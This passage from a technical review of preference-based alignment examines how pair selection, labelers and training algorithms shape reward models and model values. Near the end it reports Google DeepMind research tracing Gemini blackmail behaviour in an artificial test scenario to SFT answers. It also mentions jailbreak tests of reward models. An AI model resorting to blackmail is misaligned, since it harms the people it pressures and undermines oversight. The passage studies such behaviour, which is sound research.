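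Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the scores that standard training gives to the other responses, even with perfect information about how the labelers would judge every pair. They propose giving each response a weight $w_i$ and minimising

$$-\sum_{i,j} w_i\, w_j\, p_{ij}\,\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

plus a weighted penalty on large scores. To set the weights, they represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-duplicates therefore split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. If labelers' preferences change smoothly across this space, a sufficiently close duplicate has almost no effect on the scores.

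Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labeler, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored those about art highest. The scores from the weighted method hardly changed.

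The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they don't claim to know how common it is in real datasets. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and what counts as the space of possible responses. Two texts that differ by a single "not" may count as similar, yet labelers could feel very differently about them.

### Do the results carry over to real reward models?

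Most of these theorems concern one prompt and a fixed list of responses, with enough labels to know the win rate for every pair. In a real dataset, a response often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from features the response shares with others. Gölz and colleagues leave this generalisation out of their analysis.

If a reward model learns to recognise taking a side (A), setting out both sides (B) and declining to answer (C) as kinds of answer that recur across thousands of prompts, the frequency of each kind should matter just as the frequency of each individual response did. The Paris test gives this some support, since the near-duplicates changed the result even though each description appeared in only one comparison. But generalisation could also help if a prompt reveals what sort of answer the user wants. The reward model can then score the same kind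 of answer differently for different users, so less of the disagreement remains hidden.

Shared features can also cause new failures. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each score has to be a weighted sum of features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank a response below one that every labeler likes less. Borda count never makes this error.

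A value that all labelers hold strongly is less likely to be overridden. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves that if all labelers object to unsafe behaviour more strongly than they differ about anything else, a reward model trained on unlimited data from all of them ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. A large enough group can still determine what the model learns about everything else. In simulated control tasks, the researchers took ten times as much data from people with one goal as from the others. The reward model still favoured safe behaviour, but it overrated behaviour that suited the majority's goal.

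The misfit may also be small in practice. Xing applied the loop check to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, no set of scores could represent 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. These votes rank whole models and combine all kinds of prompts, so they are weak evidence about contested questions, where we expect labelers to disagree most.

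### Distributions of scores and separate groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. One version can represent the political example exactly: A has a 55% chance of scoring above both other responses and a 45% chance of scoring below both, while B always scores above C. With enough labels on all three pairs, how often each pair appears relative to the others no longer matters. But if labelers never compare B with C, the data still can't show which of the two scores higher.

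This approach can keep the choice of pairs from deciding whose view wins, but the developer still has to choose how to rank responses using the distributions. Ranking them by median score puts A first, while ranking them by a low percentile, to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, puts B first. Ranking them by average score depends on how far apart the scores are, which can't be determined from these labels.

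Ranking by a low percentile helped on HH-RLHF, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking by the first percentile reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

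Another option is to learn what different groups want, but this is difficult when the groups are unknown. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise labels alone cannot in general identify hidden types of labeler, so rankings of three or more responses are needed.

If the developer knows who belongs to which group, the policy can answer members of different groups differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this to extend Nash learning to overlapping groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method divides each label's influence by the probability of selecting its pair, so a label on a rarely shown pair counts for more.

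They tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With moderately noisy choices ($s = 4$), the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.105 when the pairs were random and 1.093 when the current policy helped choose them, so pair selection made little difference. Under ordinary Nash learning, it was 1.267. Without noise, the worst-off group's distortion was higher under ordinary Nash learning (1.28) than when the four coffees were served at random (1.12).

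The method requires every pair to have a known, nonzero probability of being selected. It also applies to a single prompt with a short list of responses. If group membership carries no information about people's preferences, the lower limit that Gölz and colleagues found applies again, however the developer chooses the pairs.

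## What do randomly sampled pairs differ in?

The theory so far takes the differences within pairs as given. When pairs are sampled randomly, as is usual, those differences depend on what the language models happen to write. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, collected five responses to each of 4,000 prompts, using four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.0. The responses vary in quality, since the smallest model tends to write the weakest answers, but the method doesn't ensure that they differ in values.

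### Counting values and comparing responses

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out which values preference datasets contain. The researchers sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand into seven value categories, then trained a classifier to label the rest of that dataset and two others. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the hand-sorted texts, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. In the full HH-RLHF dataset, the classifier put 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected texts under wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each under justice and rights.

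This is only weak evidence that the responses in a pair rarely differ in values. Each text included the conversation that both responses share, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may not have reached the part that differs. The totals can also be equal because differences within pairs cancel out. And the categories describe what the user asked about as much as the stance of the answer.

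Movva and colleagues avoid these problems by analysing the difference between the two responses directly. They call a feature a measurable preference if it differs within the pairs of a dataset, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response labelers picked. Formality, for example, is measurable if some pairs set a formal response against a casual one, and expressed if labelers tend to favor one style over the other.

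Their method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a record of how the two responses differ, though not one that a person could read. To make it readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components:

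$$e(y_1) - e(y_2) \;\approx\; \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, v_j$$

Here $e(y)$ is the embedding of response $y$, each $v_j$ is a direction the network learns from the whole dataset, and $z_j$ is the amount of that direction in this pair. The network may use 32 directions in all, but only an average of about four per pair, and the rest of the $z_j$ are zero. A positive $z_j$ means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative one means the second does. The $z_j$ play the same role as the feature differences $d$ in the earlier theory, except that nobody has to list the features in advance.

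Next, to put each feature into words, a language model reads five pairs with high values of $z_j$ and writes a short description of what sets the first response apart, such as "uses emojis". A second model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed, depending on the dataset. None of the steps so far uses the labels, so a developer could use these features for the early check for gaps described above.

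Only the last step, a logistic regression for each feature, needs the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

The term $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which the researchers include because labelers often favour longer responses, and $\alpha$ is a constant. They convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature and its length stays the same.

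The features capture much, but not all, of what drives the labels. In predicting labels, they achieve on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, with 93% for LMArena (the newer name of Chatbot Arena) but only 30% for HH-RLHF. The embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers. There are also only 32 features, so a rare difference is unlikely to get one, even if it is important. A difference missing from the list may therefore still be present in the data, and its absence is only a reason to check for a gap.

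### Style in PRISM, content in Community Alignment

Two datasets show how much the source of the responses matters. Both used the same wording to invite people to talk to a language model about something that represented their values.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants rated answers to their opening prompts from up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21. The highest-rated model then wrote two responses to each later message. Kirk and colleagues found that these later responses were more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and received more similar ratings.

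*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. One model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses, but for most of them it was instructed to express diverse values.

Movva and colleagues found different kinds of features in the two datasets. These are some of them:

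| Dataset | How one response differs from the other | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | 23% | +44 points |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 points |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 points |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 points |
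| Community Alignment | Focuses on luxury and exclusivity | 10% | −10 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 points |

In PRISM, the responses mostly differ in whether and how a model engages with a question. On abortion, for instance, one response gives substantive information and the other doesn't. Labels on such pairs can teach a model to answer in a neutral tone, but they reveal little about which considerations people want an answer to emphasise. Pairs in Community Alignment differ more in the advice itself.

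That makes some disagreements between groups visible. The preference for traditional, cautious advice varied significantly with labelers' country, and the preference about sustainability varied with their politics. But the largest effect in the dataset was still about style, a 48-point penalty for prose instead of lists. Individuals also differed most on this preference, and the researchers estimate that 18% of labelers prefer paragraphs.

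Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets mainly to how the responses were sampled. That is plausible, but the datasets differed in other ways too. Kirk and colleagues told their models to use no more than 50 words, which leaves little room for detailed advice. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the dataset, notes that its 21 models were at the frontier in 2023. Newer models may refuse less often. The prompts also differed. PRISM encouraged people to raise controversial subjects, whereas the instructions for generating Community Alignment's ready-made prompts excluded politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Many of those prompts were about subjects such as travel or writing, though labelers also wrote their own prompts.

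An expressed preference isn't necessarily a value. The examples suggest that the 34-point penalty for sustainability may reflect a dislike of irrelevant advice. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment, and the labeler chose a response that just described outfits. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of the labelers place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

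The regression can't separate the two explanations because it measures correlation with the labels, not their cause. A reward model can't separate them either if sustainability comes up mostly where it is irrelevant. It could learn to penalize any mention of the environment, even in answers to questions about it.

### Opposite preferences about refusal

Some randomly sampled pairs differ in refusal, because models differ in which requests they refuse. This difference appears in 16% of the LMArena pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, and refusing goes with a win rate 31 points lower, the largest effect of any feature in the dataset. In the pairs where this difference was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic or sexual request for good reason while the other had complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. Responses that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions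 also did 14 points worse, and this remained true after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

HH-RLHF's labelers, who judged some of the pairs specifically for harmlessness, had the opposite preference. Responses that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, responses that fulfilled a harmful request had a win rate 34 points lower.

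The three datasets disagree about refusal because of who labeled them and why. Pair selection doesn't explain the disagreement, since all three can measure a preference about refusal. LMArena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, and someone who has just asked for an explicit story has little reason to vote for a refusal. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and the conflicting labels may partly cancel. In that case, the number of pairs about refusal from each source helps determine when the model refuses.

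Movva and colleagues tested a remedy by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model had learned to favour unsafe answers. The new one did better than chance but still got more than half the questions wrong. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and instruction-following, didn't change significantly.

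Swapping the labels worked only because the pairs already contained the right contrast. It also overrides the voters' choices, which is a decision about values that the developer has to defend. The swapped labels could lead a reward model to favour refusing harmless requests as well, and mathematics scores wouldn't show this.

LMArena also uses these votes to rank models. When the researchers recalculated its ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Some of the apparent difference in quality between models was therefore a difference in how willing they were to comply.

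### How much of what people prefer do models write?

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) observes that PRISM's design is based on the assumption that diverse users or models will produce diverse preferences or responses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether diverse models produce diverse responses by comparing what people choose with what models write.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as diversity, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

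The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries that Community Alignment later covered. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity hacks or for help talking to one's mother. For each prompt, they picked one of four responses: two that expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one that was balanced, and Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. About 70% of the prompts tested one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. On these prompts, a secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores.

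On everyday requests, people's positions varied widely within each of the five countries, but the national distributions looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions do distinguish countries in the World Values Survey, but its questions concern matters such as God and abortion.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response that people had seen. In English, almost every model score fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

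The 41% depends on whether choices of the default answer are counted. How often participants picked it ranged from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. The main analysis leaves those choices out because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, so including it would give people two options at one end and one at the other. But the default was also a real answer that many people liked best. Including those choices shifts the human scores towards self-expression, which would probably raise the 41%. Even then, a substantial number of people in every country lean towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular-rational values remains balanced.

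The models' scores were somewhat more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The models' values are therefore most uniform in English, the language of most preference data.

### Asking for responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues also sampled sets of four responses, the usual maximum in preference collection, and counted how often at least one expressed a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

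Taking more samples is an inefficient fix. If a model gave a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt, four independent samples would include at least one about 15% of the time, and raising that to 60% would take 23 samples. If some prompts never elicit a traditional answer, reaching 60% would take even more samples or be impossible.

Raising the temperature didn't reliably produce different stances either, since a model can word the same stance in many ways. When the user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four independent samples with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind in each.

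Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling instead, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They prompt a single model to write the whole set at once: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." One of GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinating user then suggested working on the task for just five minutes, while another defended slowing down and enjoying a conversation. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the prompt names neither. The models could evidently express these values but rarely did so by default.

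To test whether this affects what a model learns, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first contains four responses to each prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B generated independently. The second contains PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. The third contains responses that Llama 3.3 70B generated with negatively correlated sampling.

A GPT-4o judge then acted as a labeler with one fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional response. Zhang and colleagues trained models on its choices, and the same judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on the value in question. These are the results of DPO with the smaller of two models, Llama 3.1 8B:

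| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Fine-tuning raised win rates from near chance to roughly 70–90% for three of the values, but to only 55–70% for secular-rational values. Zhang and colleagues' summary, which gives around 70–90% for all their fine-tuning methods, therefore overstates the results for secular-rational values. Negatively-correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was a test in which the researchers put ten examples of the preferred responses into the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, and it moved away from survival values.

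The first and third datasets give the cleanest comparison because they use the same prompts and judge, and the same model wrote the responses. Independent samples did badly largely because the responses in each pair differed so little in the relevant value. When the judge found no difference, the researchers picked the label at random.

The comparison with the 21 models is harder to interpret because PRISM's short responses had less room to express any values. They also caused a problem in reinforcement learning, where models trained on them for traditional or survival values with a weak KL penalty ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

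An AI judge was a sensible labeler because its goal was known and identical across datasets, whereas a human crowd would have brought its own mixture of preferences. The judge's errors therefore can't easily explain why models learned so much more from one dataset than from another. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of test pairs for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. But the same judge also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the trained models more traditional or like them better.

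Zhang and colleagues also consider their positive result weaker than their negative one. Ordinary sampling failed on two broad dimensions, which is enough to show that it leaves out important preferences. The new prompt succeeded on both but might still not bring out others, such as how frank a response should be.

When a prompt asks for "diverse values", the model that responds also selects which values to include. Llama 3.3 70B's selections determined which contrasts Community Alignment's labelers saw, including environmental advice about formal wear. Nearly half of the sets in the coverage test still had no survival-oriented response.

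In Community Alignment, the first turn of a conversation includes the model's ordinary answer, but in later turns all four responses come from this prompt. Those later turns therefore leave out the ordinary answer, even though it was the most popular option in some countries in the survey. A developer who cares about a particular value could name it in the prompt. This would give the developer more control over the pairs, but the developer's choice of values would also matter more.

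Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, go further in that direction. They argue that both PRISM and Community Alignment mostly capture preferences about generic assistant answers instead of the cultural values behind them. They built their own dataset from the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to an international values survey. A language model turns each person's answers into everyday dilemmas and writes two responses to each, one that fits the person's stated values and one that contradicts them. The responses in each pair are therefore meant to differ in values, and the one that fits the person's survey answers counts as chosen.

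In tests for five countries, DPO on these pairs reduced the distance between a model's answers and a country's cultural profile by up to 27.7% and did better than DPO on Community Alignment. But nobody in the survey compared the two responses in a pair. The labels depend on a language model's prediction of how, for example, someone who ranks family above work would want an assistant to answer a question about a job offer.

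## Do comparisons change a model's values, or are they set earlier?

PLURAL's pairs are designed to differ in values, unlike most ordinary pairs. A model that trains on ordinary pairs has normally been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, which may already have taught it how to answer contested questions. If training on ordinary pairs then doesn't change its stances, pair selection affects a model's values less than the theory suggests.

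### Stances before and after preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' stances throughout both stages. They drew 550 questions that call for a value judgment from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular checkpoints, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Value drift is the change in the average of these probabilities over a training stage, so a drift of +0.38 towards neutrality means that the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points. They checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

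Researchers fine-tuned four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

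Models trained on each dataset shifted toward the stance most common in it. GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to engage and 38% were balanced answers. People mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learn the stances in them.

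Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on 60,908 pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard form of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) trains on the pairs directly, as DPO does, but without a reference model. The researchers conclude that preference training on these datasets causes little or no drift. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer changed as follows:

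| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

"Little or no drift" describes the DPO row well, but not the whole table. SimPO moved support for immigration more than SFT on Alpaca had. Almost all of PPO's and SimPO's gains came from answers that had been neutral. A general preference for helpful answers could explain this if the model had learned from WildChat to refuse, as the model in the accompanying plots had. A model that refuses less often will take sides more often, even if the two responses in each pair rarely took different sides.

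### Pairs with opposite stances

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak drift to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same stance. They compared the stance probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the two responses in each pair, and in both datasets most pairs differed very little. This agrees with the audits of ordinary pairs.

To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a large value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting response was always the chosen one in the first condition, and they swapped the labels in the second. The pairs were otherwise identical, so any difference between the conditions must come from the labels.

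The table shows results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured. The last two columns are averages of the researchers' results over all 11 topics.

| Algorithm | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | All topics, support chosen | All topics, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
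| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

With DPO, comparisons can change a model's stances a lot after SFT. These pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 for ordinary pairs.

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards, but moves the model only partway towards a stance it leans against. On immigration, one model's probability of opposition rose by 0.46 at the expense of neutral answers, while support fell by only 0.06. The pattern isn't general, though, because the same model's probability of opposition on abortion rose by 0.90, and over all topics it moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits the pattern better, moving by an average of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition.

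DPO sometimes removed the rejected stance without teaching the chosen one. When the labels favoured opposition to climate action, the Qwen model's support fell by 0.37, but its opposition rose by only 0.08, and most of the remaining shift was toward neutral answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also points out that the DPO loss allows this.

### Why did the algorithms behave so differently?

One explanation for why DPO moves a model less against its existing lean is that DPO rescales the reference model's odds. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by ten, a stance that began at 30% rises to 81%, while one that began at 5% rises only to 34%. This is simpler than the explanation from Bhatia and colleagues, who attribute the effect to a training signal that is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability. Their explanation is doubtful because every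 pair has the same weight of 0.5 at the first step of DPO, however likely its responses are.

They attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger drifts in their tests. The response pairs may also be responsible. None included a neutral response, so the reward model had no direct evidence about how neutral answers compare with either side. After training on WildChat, the policy wrote mostly neutral answers, and PPO can only learn from responses the policy writes.

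The results after SFT on Alpaca support this second explanation. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca took sides more often, and PPO then raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. Bhatia and colleagues report exactly these same drifts for both a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a copying error. If either set is right, PPO can reverse a model's stance even with a KL penalty.

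SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. The researchers attribute its modest effect to the training signal fading once the model reaches that margin. But changing the margin made little difference, and they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for SimPO and PPO. They took these settings from published recommendations, so the results are a fair guide to what each recipe does in practice, but not to how much of the difference comes from the algorithms themselves.

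The value-gap explanation also predicts that every algorithm should move stances further with the constructed pairs than with UltraFeedback, but only DPO clearly did. In the supporting condition, PPO's effect on immigration fell from +0.11 with UltraFeedback to zero with the constructed pairs, and SimPO's fell from +0.18 to +0.15. The comparison is imperfect because UltraFeedback supplied more than six times as many pairs and its results may come from a different model. Still, a small value gap seems to explain why ordinary pairs hardly moved stances under DPO, while it explains much less about PPO and SimPO.

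### What happens when the labels conflict?

In the constructed dataset, every label on a topic favoured the same side. Real labelers disagree, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of answers in the training data. They compared Democrats with Republicans, more educated people with less educated people, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else, using only multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which the two groups' majority answers differed. For each comparison, they built 11 training sets, with one group's answers making up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples and the other group's making up the rest.

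Every comparison in the DPO data paired one group's majority answer with the other's, and the mixture determined how often each was the chosen response. The two responses therefore differed in values as much as the questions allowed, and only the labels varied.

The researchers trained three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. All began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with a higher reward than the group's average. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so a model usually entered the last stage without a strong preference.

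A model's agreement score is the share of its answers that match the first group, out of those that match either group. If 70% of the training examples favour Democrats and the score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The next table shows the average amplification across the three models, the three pairs of groups, and every mixture from 10% to 90% except the balanced one. The highest possible average is 25 points.

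| Training path | Questions covered in training, reworded | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions the data covered, a modest majority in the data became a large majority in the models' answers. On other questions, the models also moved towards the more common group, but by less than the imbalance in the data. That effect was clearest for mixtures between 30% and 70% and levelled off outside that range.

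The DPO equations explain why a small majority of labels can have such a large effect. If a share $p$ of the labels favours answer $y_1$ over $y_2$, the best-fitting difference in their scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The policy with those scores satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

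Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. When 70% of the labels favour $y_1$, the last term is about 8.5, which multiplies the reference model's odds by roughly 4,800. A model that started undecided would then give the majority's answer almost every time. Real training runs usually stop before reaching this solution, but DPO pushes the model toward it.

SFT amplifies the majority's view for a different reason. A model trained on a 70/30 mixture reproduces it accurately by giving the majority's answer a probability of 0.7, but the agreement score counts only the model's most likely answer, which is always the majority's. When the researchers used full probabilities instead, amplification persisted but fell most for SFT. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, with scores that roughly matched the mixture.

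### Undoing a preference

If exactly half the labels favour each answer, the last term of the equation is zero, and DPO does not push the model away from its starting point. A model that already prefers one answer can therefore keep that preference after training on balanced comparisons. SFT on balanced examples instead trains the model to make both answers equally likely, whatever its earlier preference.

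Liu and colleagues found this difference when they retrained a Llama 3.1 8B model that SFT had trained only on Republican majority answers. A second round of SFT made the model neutral when half the new examples favoured Democrats, while DPO needed about 70%. GRPO did not make it neutral with any mixture, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers.

The researchers had turned off the KL penalty, so it didn't cause that failure. GRPO learns from differences in reward among eight sampled answers. If all eight are Republican, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. The same limitation could affect any method that trains on a model's own responses, including DPO with pairs the current model wrote.

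Even when DPO reversed a preference, much of the original one remained in the model. The researchers halved the final training stage's change to the parameters in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers. On covered questions, 94% of the Democratic answers turned Republican again when DPO had caused the switch, compared with 38% when a second round of SFT had. The difference was smaller for switches in the other direction, at 59% for DPO and 39% for SFT.

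These experiments measure values narrowly, by having models answer with the number of an option. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the apparent preference, so the models had partly learned to prefer certain numbers. This could explain some of the shift on questions outside the training data. Bhatia and colleagues' free-text answers are better evidence of the stances users would encounter, but the opinion mixtures are more useful for studying how each algorithm responds to conflicting labels.

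### SFT and later training in Gemini

Both sets of experiments used small models and short training runs. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reports a test on commercial models. The company's interpretability team applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

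Google DeepMind compared the SFT-only and released versions on unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, choices in ethical dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had AI judges look for unwanted behaviours. It found the two versions remarkably similar across these tests, which it had not expected, and now sees SFT as an effective place to intervene on safety.

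They warn that the claim may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since the SFT-only models had been through both. One reader commented that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning might simply be weak. If so, the result would show that this particular training did little, but stronger training of the same kind might do more. The update doesn't describe which response pairs, if any, the later stages used, so it doesn't directly test pair selection.

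Even when SFT is responsible for an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that show it often fails to remove it. Google DeepMind investigated why in a follow-up from June 2026. They studied behaviours including date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a highly artificial test scenario.

The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, keeping the prompts the same and varying which model wrote the answers. Both behaviours appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but they did not carry over in the same way with OLMo's original answers or with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The behaviours therefore came largely from the answers rather than from pretraining or the prompts.

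They then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were 540 prompts that led to roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the behaviour, even though Gemini's answers to all the other prompts stayed in the data. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks related behaviour in the remaining data compensates for the deleted examples, but they don't know which remaining examples are responsible.

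None of these experiments tested the same thing with preference pairs. If pairs work similarly, removing those in which labelers chose a bad response may do little, and a developer would need to add pairs in which they chose a better one.

### Where do the SFT answers come from?

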